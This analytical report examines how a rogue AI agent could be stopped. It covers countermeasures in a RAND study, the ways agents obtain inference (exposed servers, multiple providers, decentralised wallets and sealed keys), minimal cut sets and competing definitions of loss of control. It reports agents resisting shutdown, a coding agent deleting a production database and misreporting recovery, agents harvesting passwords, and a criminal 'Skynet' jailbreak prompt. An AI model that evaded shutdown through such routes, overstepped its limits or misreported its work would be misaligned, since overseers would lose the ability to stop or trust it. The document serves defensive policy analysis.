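*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. It covers only three measures, which could have global reach and which the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres.

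The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. Ordinary buildings offer some protection. A windowless building with metal sides weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

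Nobody could know how well this would work without trying it. The pulses might also harm power grids, and people's ability to respond, more than they harm the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. Vermeer thinks that if defenders know which machines the AI is using, cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better.

Shutting down the internet would do less damage, but it would still disrupt hospitals, banks and much else. Vermeer considers three ways to shut it down.

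| Method | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make the largest networks withdraw the routes that direct traffic | Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable | Most of these networks are probably based outside the United States, and the AI might set up other routes |
| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses | Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in allied countries | Stored records would keep most names working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses |
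| Disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling the top 10–20 exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic | There are over 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links |

None of these would destroy the copies already running. They would make it harder for an agent to spread and for its copies to coordinate, but defenders would still have to find and delete each copy, and organise the search without the internet. An internet shutdown would be much more effective against an API-dependent agent, because it would cut the copies off from their provider.

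The third option is to release other software against the AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the AI needed. The other kind would find the AI's copies and delete them. It would have an important advantage, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the AI would have only the machines it could take over. But a program that could defeat a capable rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer considers this option more promising than the others, but highly speculative.

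Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and so preventing such a crisis is essential. The study also suggests that governments could do better by planning together, so that many countries could act locally and quickly. Cutting off individual machines and data centres is much less drastic than a nuclear pulse, and the study doesn't show that it would fail.

### Recalling a model and stopping an agent

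Barnett argues that governments may be unable to take back a dangerous model once somebody has trained it. Developers make many copies of a model's weights during training, on different chips and at different stages. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not reliably prove this to another government, a problem Barnett describes as unsolved.

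Publishing the weights makes the problem worse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. To prevent people from using such a model, a government would therefore have to monitor small clusters as well as the biggest data centres. Barnett thinks preventing its use could become "effectively impossible" if the model could run on unmonitored hardware. If only a small group had the weights, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading, but confirming that they had succeeded would be very hard.

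This is a strong argument about recalling a model, but it doesn't follow that nobody can stop a particular agent that runs on it. Governments would have to find every copy of a published model to recall it, including those on drives in people's desks, whereas to stop an agent they have to find only the machines it is running on. Somebody could later start a similar agent from a remaining copy, but this would take a new decision by a person or another agent.

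Barnett also considers models that can obtain computing power, copy themselves and resist attempts to shut them down. Some of these might spread widely without being able to do much harm. Shutting down one that was also catastrophically dangerous could be "extraordinarily difficult", and Barnett cites the extreme measures in the RAND study as evidence. Here Barnett is discussing running agents, but assumes a model that can keep finding machines to run on while people try to stop it. The tests by AISI and by Air and colleagues don't show that current models can do this.

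A running agent needs scarce resources that a stored file of weights doesn't. A thousand copies using two H100s each would need 2,000 cards, which would cost around $3.6–5.8 million a month to rent. At the H100's maximum of 700 watts, the cards alone would draw 1.4 megawatts. To pay for this, the agent would need a large income and somewhere to receive it, which would give payment services and cloud companies more chances to notice. If it used hijacked machines instead, it would deprive their owners of valuable equipment.

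Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so a small number of companies could check a large share of it. The agent's computing use would be harder to spot if it took over two graphics cards from each of a thousand owners. The agent also needs less computing power as smaller models improve, and nobody keeps a list of the gaming cards that could run a compressed Qwen3.6-27B.

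Barnett recommends that governments keep AI hardware easy to find while they still can, for instance by encouraging small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying their own. Governments could also require new AI chips to report their location in order to work. These reports would give investigators a list of places to look for an agent, but would not cover chips that people already own.

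## What about agents that fit neither description?

Many agents neither run their own weights nor depend on a single provider. An agent can buy inference from several companies, take it from strangers' servers, or pay for it on a network with no central operator. Who can stop such an agent depends largely on how many other sources it could switch to after losing one.

### An open-weight model from interchangeable providers

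An agent can use an open-weight model without running the model itself, because several companies may host the same model and sell access by the token. If one closes the agent's account, the scaffold can send the whole conversation to another and continue with the same weights, and the developer that published them can't intervene. The agent loses little or no capability, since the companies differ only in how they run the model.

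If the agent has working accounts with three such companies, all three must refuse it. Each sees only an ordinary paying customer, and a company that bans the agent has no particular reason to find out where it went next.

An agent gives up this advantage if it reaches all the companies through one intermediary. Qu and colleagues mention OpenRouter, a service that offers many models through one interface and accepts cryptocurrency. OpenRouter alone can stop an agent whose only source of inference is one OpenRouter account, even if ten companies would be willing to run the model.

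### Closed models from several companies

A scaffold can also switch between closed models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. This gives the agent stronger models, but each switch changes its behavior, and the agent can't carry over records that only the previous provider can decrypt. A provider that sees only a third of the agent's requests also has less evidence that something is wrong.

Google's security analysts found an agent system with this kind of spread in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), an exposed server held a framework called exploit_agent, which its operators had connected to several leading models and some local ones. The framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an attack and ran it, without human involvement. People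 had set it up, though, and a Russian comment in its configuration file described the API keys as being for a pilot of automatic exploitation.

An agent with many sources of inference may still run on only one machine. No single model company could have stopped exploit_agent by refusing its requests, but the company hosting the server could have stopped it if the operators had no copy of the scaffold elsewhere.

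A group of agents can be spread across models in a similar way even if each member uses only one. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) describes six agents set up to keep themselves going on the open internet, with no assigned task. Two ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on a local copy of Google's open-weight Gemma. Cutting off inference to all six would have required action by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the owner of the local machine. In practice, stopping them was much easier because the researchers could halt any of the agents themselves.

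OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform whose default instructions tell the agent not to pursue self-preservation or replication. The researchers removed that instruction for their experiment, and anyone else who runs the software can do the same.

The agent that publicly attacked a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib in 2026 was also an OpenClaw agent. Whoever ran it could have stopped it by ending the program, whichever company's model it used. A maintainer can refuse such an agent's contributions and report its accounts, but can't get it shut down without finding out who runs it or which provider it calls.

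Few companies sell closed models, and they can share evidence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all American, so the US government could in principle order all three to act. The order would need to be narrower than the one that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, which covered whole models. Withdrawing every leading American model to stop one agent would do enormous damage to other customers, far more than giving each company a description of the agent's behaviour and asking it to block matching requests.

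### Other people's model servers

Some agents look for model servers that somebody has connected to the internet without a password, instead of paying for inference or stealing a provider's key. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports that the security organisations SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, in 130 countries. Besides producing text, about half could call tools, which an agent's model must be able to do.

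It's unclear from the count how many of those servers run a model good enough to drive an agent. But even if only one in a hundred of the tool-using servers did, an agent would have about 875 to choose from. Each owner can cut the agent off by setting a password or a firewall rule, but this protects only their own server.

Much of the exposure comes from default settings. Ollama requires no password on its usual port, and LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to models, requires one only if an administrator turns that setting on. Developers of such programs could reduce the supply of exposed servers for all agents by changing the defaults, but only as owners updated their software.

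Attackers already use these servers. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* (2026) describes three operators who used the company's decoy servers to run their agents between March and May 2026. According to Infobae, one sent a 140,000-character message that loaded an automated attack tool and directed it at a working French auction site. On 12 June, Sysdig (2026) observed another attacker using exposed models to drive a hacking tool.

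Who can intervene depends on where the model runs. If the server runs an open-weight model on its owner's hardware, there is no commercial provider to contact. If the server passes requests to a commercial provider through a company's paid account, the provider can refuse them too, as it can with a stolen key.

The agent also has to trust the owner of the server. The model's output determines what the agent does next, so an owner who noticed the intrusion could read the agent's plans, feed it false information or tell it to stop. One of the OpenLife agents took a comparable risk when a stranger emailed it an API key. It used the key in a command before finding out whether it could trust the sender.

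### The agent Symantec captured

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured the instructions of an agent built to find and use exposed models. Symantec had set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* explains that the operators sent their entire working prompt to this decoy, expecting a real model to carry it out.

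The prompt described about 74 tools for scanning the internet, exploiting common web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet, which is a network of hijacked machines. It instructed the model to find targets, steal passwords and keys, install programs that mine cryptocurrency, and then keep going. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. At ten seconds a step, that would take more than eleven days.

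The operators called this "Skynet" mode, after the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films. They also wrote a jailbreak, a set of instructions meant to overcome a model's safeguards. It described reading secret keys as ordinary development work and banned words such as "illegal" from the model's replies. The jailbreak suggests that the operators expected some of the exposed servers to give them access to commercial models.

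The agent also had tools for finding more leaked keys and open servers, so Symantec thinks its designers meant it to sustain itself, with each break-in supplying resources for the next. It wouldn't have to earn money, because its victims would pay for its inference.

People built this agent, chose its goals and sent it instructions to commit crimes, which it followed. Nothing in the capture suggests that it escaped or acted against its operators' wishes, so it was not rogue by the definition used here, and TechRadar's headline, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, is misleading.

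The honeypot had logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses by the time Symantec published its report. The total covers everyone who contacted the honeypot, and most of the requests were searches for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files, so it has little to do with how active the agent was.

Symantec's report doesn't give the number of attackers behind the requests or the number of victims the agent compromised. TechRadar writes that the attackers stole login details and installed mining software, but the honeypot couldn't have shown this because, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) notes, it didn't run the attackers' tools. The researchers have no evidence that the tool has been used in real large-scale attacks, according to iXBT Live's *Вредоносный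 ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, which summarises an article in The Register.

Symantec did receive a working piece of the operation. A day after the prompt arrived, another address asked the decoy to decode text that turned out to be a script for installing mining software, apparently on security-camera servers. A miner installed this way would run without a model, so cutting off the agent's inference would not stop it.

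Defenders could stop the agent itself by closing every exposed server it could use for inference, or by shutting down its scaffold, which would require finding every machine from which the operators ran the tools. The second task may well be smaller, though the operators could restart the agent on another machine.

### Decentralised computing and sealed keys

Other designs aim to remove the account and the operator as well. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes networks that sell computing to anyone, including a program, without an account. The buyer pays through a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain so that no single party can alter it. An agent can hold its own wallet on the blockchain, and Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level.

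The agent also needs somewhere to keep the wallet's private key. If its creator has a copy, the creator can take the money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that generate their keys inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The creator then can't extract the keys, inspect the agent's state or sign transactions for it. Hu and Fangting conclude that none of the parties the agent relies on can stop it.

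Protected hardware can hide a key from the machine's owner, but it can't prevent the owner from turning the machine off. If the agent has no copy elsewhere, it stops, and if nobody can recover the sealed keys, its money is stuck too. Copies on other people's machines would solve this, but then the agent's protection from shutdown comes from the number of owners rather than the hardware.

In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent with the same dependence. Its weights were derived mathematically from its private key, and a public blockchain rejected any step that used different weights. The agent ran for 2.36 days, during which its host had to resume it twice. Suzuki acknowledges that whoever operates the single host can halt or seize the agent. Its neural network takes up only 1,664 bytes, about 32 million times less than the weights of Qwen3.6-27B. A language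 model of useful size would need a GPU server, which would have an owner.

Spore.fun is the best-known attempt to run such agents. Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, a project that offers computing in protected hardware, launched it in 2024. Its agents use language models, hold their own wallets and social media accounts, and issue cryptocurrency tokens to fund themselves. They also produce successor agents. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who own a parent agent's tokens vote on its successor's characteristics and purpose. When the total value of an agent's tokens falls below a set level, the agent "dies" and its remaining money goes back to its parent.

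*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* presents Spore.fun as evidence that agents can already operate without any human being able to intervene and stop them. It may be true that nobody can read or change what happens inside the protected hardware. But the agents buy inference from someone, run on machines that someone owns, and use social media accounts that a platform can close. They also need people to keep buying their tokens. If buyers lose interest, the agents run out of money without anyone deciding to shut them down.

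Hu and Fangting list ways to act against such a system from outside the blockchain. Websites can stop listing an agent's tokens, stablecoin issuers can freeze its money, and services that feed outside information to blockchains can refuse to deal with it. Acting on the blockchain itself is much harder. In 2016, participants had to push through a disputed change to the entire network to halt one rogue program, The DAO.

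Running out of money also may not stop an agent permanently. If its state survives on the network, it can start again when anybody sends it funds, perhaps years later. Similarly, anyone with a new API key can restart an ordinary agent from its stored scaffold.

### Four levels of self-sovereignty

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an agent that gets what it needs to keep running without ongoing human involvement. They describe four levels of independence along a spectrum.

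| Level | What the agent can do | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor, the host or the provider |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and cover its own costs | The host or the provider |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies on new machines faster than others remove them | A provider that every copy needs, or all the hosts together |
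| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own strategies, tools and code when conditions change | The same parties as at level 3, but the agent may replace them before they act |

The last column applies minimal cut sets to Qu and colleagues' levels. At level 2, a sponsor can no longer stop the agent by declining to pay, but they identify a "choke point" in the agent's dependence on a particular host or on an account tied to somebody's identity. The agent can have plenty of money and still have nowhere to run if it loses that host or account.

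Conway's "Automaton" is a 2026 project for agents that pay their own running costs. Such an agent can buy services with cryptocurrency without relying on a human sponsor, but if it buys both its machine and its inference from one company, that company can stop it no matter how much it has earned.

A single provider can also shut down an agent that replicates, if every copy uses that provider's closed model. Qu and colleagues require that no single party can easily shut the agent down, so such an agent falls short of level 3 even if it copies itself faster than owners remove it.

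However, an agent that buys inference could in principle reach level 4 if it had several independent sellers and could keep running after losing any one of them. Qu and colleagues clearly have buying in mind, since they count inference among the agent's costs and expect the agent to pay with cryptocurrency. As with stolen keys, the agent would generally need to replace a lost seller while it still had another.

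The developer's control also depends on who holds the money. If all the copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer can cripple them by emptying it. Separate wallets remove this control. Qu and colleagues also describe a compromise in which each copy keeps enough money to run and sends part of the rest to the developer. They expect arrangements that profit developers to appear before fully independent ones.

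### Agents still earn too little

Qu and colleagues say that fully self-sovereign agents don't exist yet, and their evidence is mostly economic. In a 2025 result on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, an agent called Manus completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Newer models may do considerably better. Qu and colleagues also point out that small errors build up over long jobs. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

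Their most encouraging example is an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would make around $860 in 30 days, enough to rent an A100 only at prices near the bottom of the range that Air and colleagues give, with little left for anything else. Qu and colleagues complain that few tests measure both what an agent earns and what it spends, so a task that counts as a success may still lose money.

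In OpenLife, a longer trial, Masumori and colleagues gave their agents a starting balance of $600, but none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May 2026, the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day to keep them running. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had put together, which was the first money any of them had earned independently.

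Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. The agents were much worse at finding useful work than at doing work they were given. They also ran into phone verification, CAPTCHAs and other barriers in systems designed for human users, and people had to create accounts for them. An agent trying to switch providers would face many of the same barriers, except where a seller asks only for cryptocurrency.

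Qu and colleagues reject the objection that agents can't support themselves. They argue that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything or all the time, that it might find one narrow business that works, and that costs are falling. This is reasonable, but most of the decentralised agents they know of depend on a single source of income, usually issuing tokens. Stealing inference is a simpler way round the problem, and Symantec's capture suggests that criminals are already designing agents to do it.

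Qu and colleagues also respond to the view that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents through central control. They argue that an agent can spread across companies and countries and pay from its own wallet, so central control would affect how common such agents are but not whether they exist.

This is a good argument that someone will eventually build such an agent, but a much weaker argument that people can't stop a particular one. The companies involved may still be few, and making such agents rare would be a considerable achievement. Qu and colleagues respond that even a few agents could do a lot of harm, as early computer viruses did. That is possible, but agents have so far struggled to sell a book, and the harm depends on what they can do.

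### Minimal cut sets compared

*Conversable Complexity* (2026) summarises an argument by Hu and Rong that an agent's autonomy depends on its infrastructure as well as its model's capability. Counting the parties who would have to act to shut the agent down makes this more precise.

The table below compares the arrangements using an invented agent with five copies on machines H1 to H5. Unless the row says otherwise, each machine has a different owner, and {H1–H5} means all five owners acting together. The agent can keep running with any one copy and any one source of inference. The table leaves out the agent's operator, who may have disappeared or may not want to stop it.

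| Arrangement | Minimal cut sets | Fewest parties needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calls one provider, P | {P}, {H1–H5} | 1 |
| Runs its own weights on all five machines | {H1–H5} | 5 |
| Runs its own weights on five machines rented from one cloud company, C | {C} | 1 |
| Rents an open-weight model from P1, P2 and P3 | {P1, P2, P3}, {H1–H5} | 3 |
| Rents the same model from the same companies through one router, R | {R}, {P1, P2, P3}, {H1–H5} | 1 |
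| Switches between closed models from companies A, B and D | {A, B, D}, {H1–H5} | 3 |
| Uses exposed models belonging to E1, E2 and E3, and E4's gateway to provider P | {E1, E2, E3, E4}, {E1, E2, E3, P}, {H1–H5} | 4 |
| Runs on five protected machines, buys inference from S1 and S2, and keeps all its money in a stablecoin issued by T | {T}, {S1, S2}, {H1–H5} | 1 |
| The same, but with a cryptocurrency that nobody can freeze | {S1, S2}, {H1–H5} | 2 |

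In the stablecoin row, T stops the agent by freezing its money, so the copies would keep running until they used up the time and inference they had already paid for. In the exposed-servers row, P can replace E4 because the gateway is useless without P's model, but P can do nothing about the other three servers.

An agent with its own weights can be the hardest kind to stop or one of the easiest, depending on how many owners its machines have. If it runs on machines with five different owners, all five must act to stop it. A cloud company can by itself stop an agent that runs on five of its machines, whereas an agent that switches between three companies' closed models would keep running if only one of them cut it off.

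The agent that rents an open-weight model and the one that switches between closed models have cut sets of the same size, but the open-weight agent would be easier to restart. If P1, P2 and P3 all refuse, it can look for a fourth company that hosts the same model, or download the weights and run them itself. An agent that needs a leading closed model has few alternatives once A, B and D refuse.

A shutdown is also less likely to succeed when more parties have to act. If each party has a 90% chance of acting when asked, independently of the others, a single provider will stop its agent 90% of the time. Three providers will all act 73% of the time, and five owners will all act 59% of the time.

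Those percentages hold only if the parties are separate. If P1, P2 and P3 all rent their GPUs from the same cloud company, that company can cut off the agent's inference without their help, but doing so would also cut off all three parties' other customers.

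## When does a rogue agent count as uncontrolled?

OpenAI could at any time have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but for more than a week it didn't know it had a reason to. Whether those agents were out of control depends on what control means, and published definitions of "loss of control" differ on that.

### What the definitions turn on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a consensus document by a large group of experts, describes loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report doesn't explain "control", so whether an agent meets this definition depends mostly on how hard it is to regain control. If a provider can stop an agent by revoking a key, the agent doesn't meet the definition, however much harm it is doing.

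The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that this left it unclear whether to count cases where recovery was possible but extremely difficult and costly. The 2026 wording counts them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase and adds that people could lose control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system.

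The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models defines loss of control in terms of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). Losing any one of these abilities is enough, so a provider that can shut down an agent but can't get it to follow instructions has lost control under this definition. The definition also refers to a model, not an agent. Read literally, it would cover every open-weight model from the day of publication, even if nobody is running it, because the developer can no longer shut it down.

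Other definitions are also based on people's abilities, but they consider different people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) bases its definition on whether developers can still reliably predict or steer a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses whether a human operator can still prevent or constrain bad outcomes.

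RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control by whether oversight is working. In the definition, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses the AI's own behaviour instead, and covers systems that operate beyond the scope their designers or operators intended. That is close to the meaning of "rogue" used here, so almost every rogue agent would be out of control under the bill.

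| Definition | What it turns on | Would it cover an agent that one provider could stop but hasn't noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The cost of regaining control | No, because the provider could regain control cheaply |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Whether there is a clear way to regain control | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | What people can reliably do | Yes, if nobody can reliably direct it |
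| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | What developers can reliably do | Yes, if its developer can't predict or steer it |
| Institute for Security and Technology | What the operator can do | Unclear, because the operator could act if it knew |
| RAND | What oversight is achieving | Yes, if the consequences could be serious |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | What the AI is doing | Yes |

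Some writers define degrees of loss of control rather than a single threshold. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They propose three degrees: "deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded loss of control" is great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses numbered levels. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few ways remain to contain the harm.

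The choice of definition affects when an incident would trigger an emergency response. RAND notes that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for this. A government that used the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition as its threshold would have found no loss of control at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. If it had used the Senate bill's definition, it would have found one by late May, when agents were already reaching the internet without permission.

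### The off-switch view

The off-switch view is that an API-dependent agent is never fully uncontrolled, because someone can end it with one decision. Nobody seems to have published a defence of this view in those words. Qu and colleagues come closest. They describe ending an ordinary agent as trivial and reserve "self-sovereign" for agents that no single party can easily shut down. The *International AI Safety Report* supports much the same conclusion, because one company can regain control of an API-dependent agent quickly and easily.

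The view has the July incident partly on its side, because OpenAI's responders could stop the runs without outside help once they decided to.

But the view is wrong to divide agents by whether they hold their own weights, since some API-dependent agents take several decisions to stop and some weight-holding ones take only one. It makes more sense as a claim about any agent that a single decision can stop, wherever its model runs.

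It also relies on a weak sense of "can", in which anyone can open a combination safe by dialling the right numbers. A burglar who doesn't know the numbers can't open it in any useful sense. Similarly, Hugging Face didn't know which company to contact to get the agent shut down. OpenAI was able to shut it down but didn't know that there was a rogue agent to stop.

It is also unclear why it should matter so much whether one company can stop an agent alone. Two companies that answer each other's calls within minutes may stop an agent sooner than one company that isn't monitoring it.

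### The working-control view

On the working-control view, an agent is uncontrolled as long as the people who could stop it don't know to do so, or won't. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the best argument for this view in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, though they are writing about control in general. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a continuous loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Even a powerful heater can't keep a room comfortable if its thermostat measures the temperature only once a year.

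Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation, and argue that only what it will do counts towards being in control. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) similarly observe that users of coding agents always have "nominal control", because they could review every step or shut the agent down. In practice, most software engineers let the agent finish and intervene only if they dislike the result.

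However, not knowing is a different failure from being unwilling to act. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) distinguishes four ways control can break down, and events at OpenAI over the summer provide examples of three.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| People have the right information and make the wrong decision | On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew what a run was doing and let it continue |
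| Information is late, missing or wrong | OpenAI learned on 20 July of an attack that had begun on 11 July |
| People make the right decision but don't fully carry it out | OpenAI overlooked one version of the withdrawn research model until 29 July |
| People carry out the decision and the agent doesn't respond as expected | Invented: a provider revokes a key, and the agent switches to another provider |

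The working-control view is convincing when the people who could stop an agent lack the information they need, but less so when they are unwilling to stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had control of the run and used it badly. Calling that run uncontrolled would obscure that somebody chose to let it continue.

The thermostat example suggests that an agent can stay under control while its operator is away, as long as somebody checks it often enough for the speed at which things can go wrong. This answers the objection that the view seems to count any unattended agent as uncontrolled. An hour's absence matters little if an agent is sorting holiday photographs, but it matters a great deal if the agent is collecting passwords, as the agents in OpenAI's network were.

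The checking can be automatic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends measures like circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, including when groups of agents act too fast for people to intervene. A system that automatically ended suspicious runs would give a provider working control even while its staff slept. But it would have to recognise the problem, and the paper's framework deliberately leaves out detection. In July, detection took up about 97% of the time between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's first move to stop the runs.

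An agent that runs on a provider's model is therefore uncontrolled if nobody has noticed it, even though the provider could stop it. The off-switch view is wrong to count every agent that can be stopped as controlled.

### The degrees view

According to the degrees view, the degree of control depends on how many parties must act, how fast they can do it and at what cost. Several writers agree that control comes in degrees. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls loss of control "a matter of degree" and contrasts this with earlier writing that treated it as a threshold, with an AI either under human control or not. Chin and colleagues also reject a simple yes or no. But neither they nor Stix and colleagues grade control by the number of parties who must act.

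The number of parties and the speed are connected, because an agent with many copies survives until the slowest party acts. Suppose that an agent has five copies on five owners' machines, that it makes no more copies, and that each owner independently takes 20 days on average to notice and remove one. If removals happen at random at a constant rate, the first comes after 20/5 = 4 days on average, because any of the five owners might make it. The next takes another 20/4 = 5 days, and so on:

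20 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 46 days

| Owners who must act | Average time until the last copy is gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days |
| 3 | 37 days |
| 5 | 46 days |
| 10 | 59 days |

Ten owners take only about three times as long as one to finish. If each took five days on average instead of 20, all ten would finish in about 15 days, sooner than one owner who takes 20 days on average. By this measure, helping owners notice intruders quickly can matter more than reducing the number of owners who have to act.

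The number of owners matters more if some may refuse to act. One owner who never acts keeps the agent running indefinitely, and each additional owner makes a refusal more likely.

The disruption caused by stopping an agent is harder to include in the definition, because it depends on what people know. Stopping the same agent causes little disruption if the provider can identify its API key, but a great deal if the provider can't and has to withdraw a whole model.

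There is also no agreed way to combine the three measures. Shutting down one agent may require a single party that takes a week to notice it, while shutting down another may require five parties that would each act within an hour. The degrees view can describe both agents accurately, but it doesn't determine which is less controlled. An emergency team using this view would also need a threshold to know when to start work.

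### Controlled by whom?

An agent can be under one party's control but outside everyone else's. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to a particular person or group and to the level of goal they are pursuing. Hugging Face's goal in July was to keep intruders out of its servers. It regained control in that sense once the agents lost access, although it never controlled the agents themselves.

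OpenAI was the operator, provider and host. A commercial agent often has a different company in each role. Each company can stop the agent, but none has much reason to, because the operator may have lost interest, the provider may see only ordinary requests, and the host may see a program calling an API.

A state usually has to act through one of these companies. It may be able to compel a shutdown that the operator and provider don't want, but until it knows which company to order, its legal powers are no more useful than Hugging Face's were.

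Both the victim and the state therefore need to know who is behind an agent. Arbel and colleagues call the task of connecting an AI's actions to a responsible human "thin" identification. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. Each of the company's actions would carry a digital certificate that could be traced to its owners. They don't expect enough people to adopt this voluntarily, and suggest that governments require it for things such as access to computing power. A rogue agent would avoid registering if it could, so the scheme would depend on sellers refusing to serve agents without a certificate.

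The *International AI Safety Report*'s phrase "outside of anyone's control" does not distinguish between the people who might control an agent. An agent that a criminal can stop at will is under someone's control, but that does not protect the people the agent attacks.

### Control and danger

An agent can do serious harm while someone still has the power to stop it. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. That agent would have been easy to shut down. Arbel and colleagues add that the data could be recovered, although the agent had reported that it couldn't. If an agent publishes private records or sends money to a thief, shutting it down a minute later may not undo the damage.

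An agent that nobody can stop may still be too weak to do much. For example, a small model on a forgotten gaming computer could run for years, sending out requests for work that nobody answers. It would count as uncontrolled, even though it did little except use electricity.

The scale that Stix and colleagues propose does not fit an agent of this kind well. It rates scenarios on severity and persistence. Persistence covers both how hard it is to prevent further unwanted actions by the AI and how hard it is to interrupt a harmful process that the AI has already started. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarizes the scale's three degrees as combinations of high and low values, which leaves one of the four combinations without a name.

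| | Low persistence | High persistence |
|---|---|---|
| **Low severity** | Deviation | No category |
| **High severity** | Bounded loss of control | Strict loss of control |

The weak agent on the gaming computer belongs in the empty cell. None of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues plotted could have fallen there, because they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes. They acknowledge that the two axes are not always equivalent. Their method suits scenarios in which a longer disaster costs more, but it can't show whether agents that are hard to stop also tend to be harmful.

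Barnett separates the two questions more sharply. He lists the release of autonomous models and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as separate events, and rates both "almost impossible" to reverse. A government could face either event without the other.

When someone can stop an agent, the danger depends heavily on how soon they do it. OpenAI's agents read 956 passwords and keys on 19 July, or about 170 an hour if the rate was steady. At that rate, stopping them within an hour of the alert would have left only about 170 to replace. But an agent that needed only one password to do irreparable damage could have done it in the first minute.

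### What has to survive for an agent to escape?

Arbel and colleagues doubt that an agent has necessarily escaped when a person, or the model itself, copies the model's weights out of the developer's systems, although this is often called "escaping". For legal purposes, they treat an agent as whatever holds together a coherent set of goals, which may include memory, the current conversation and a group of helper agents as well as weights. A bare copy of the weights contains no record of the task the agent was working on.

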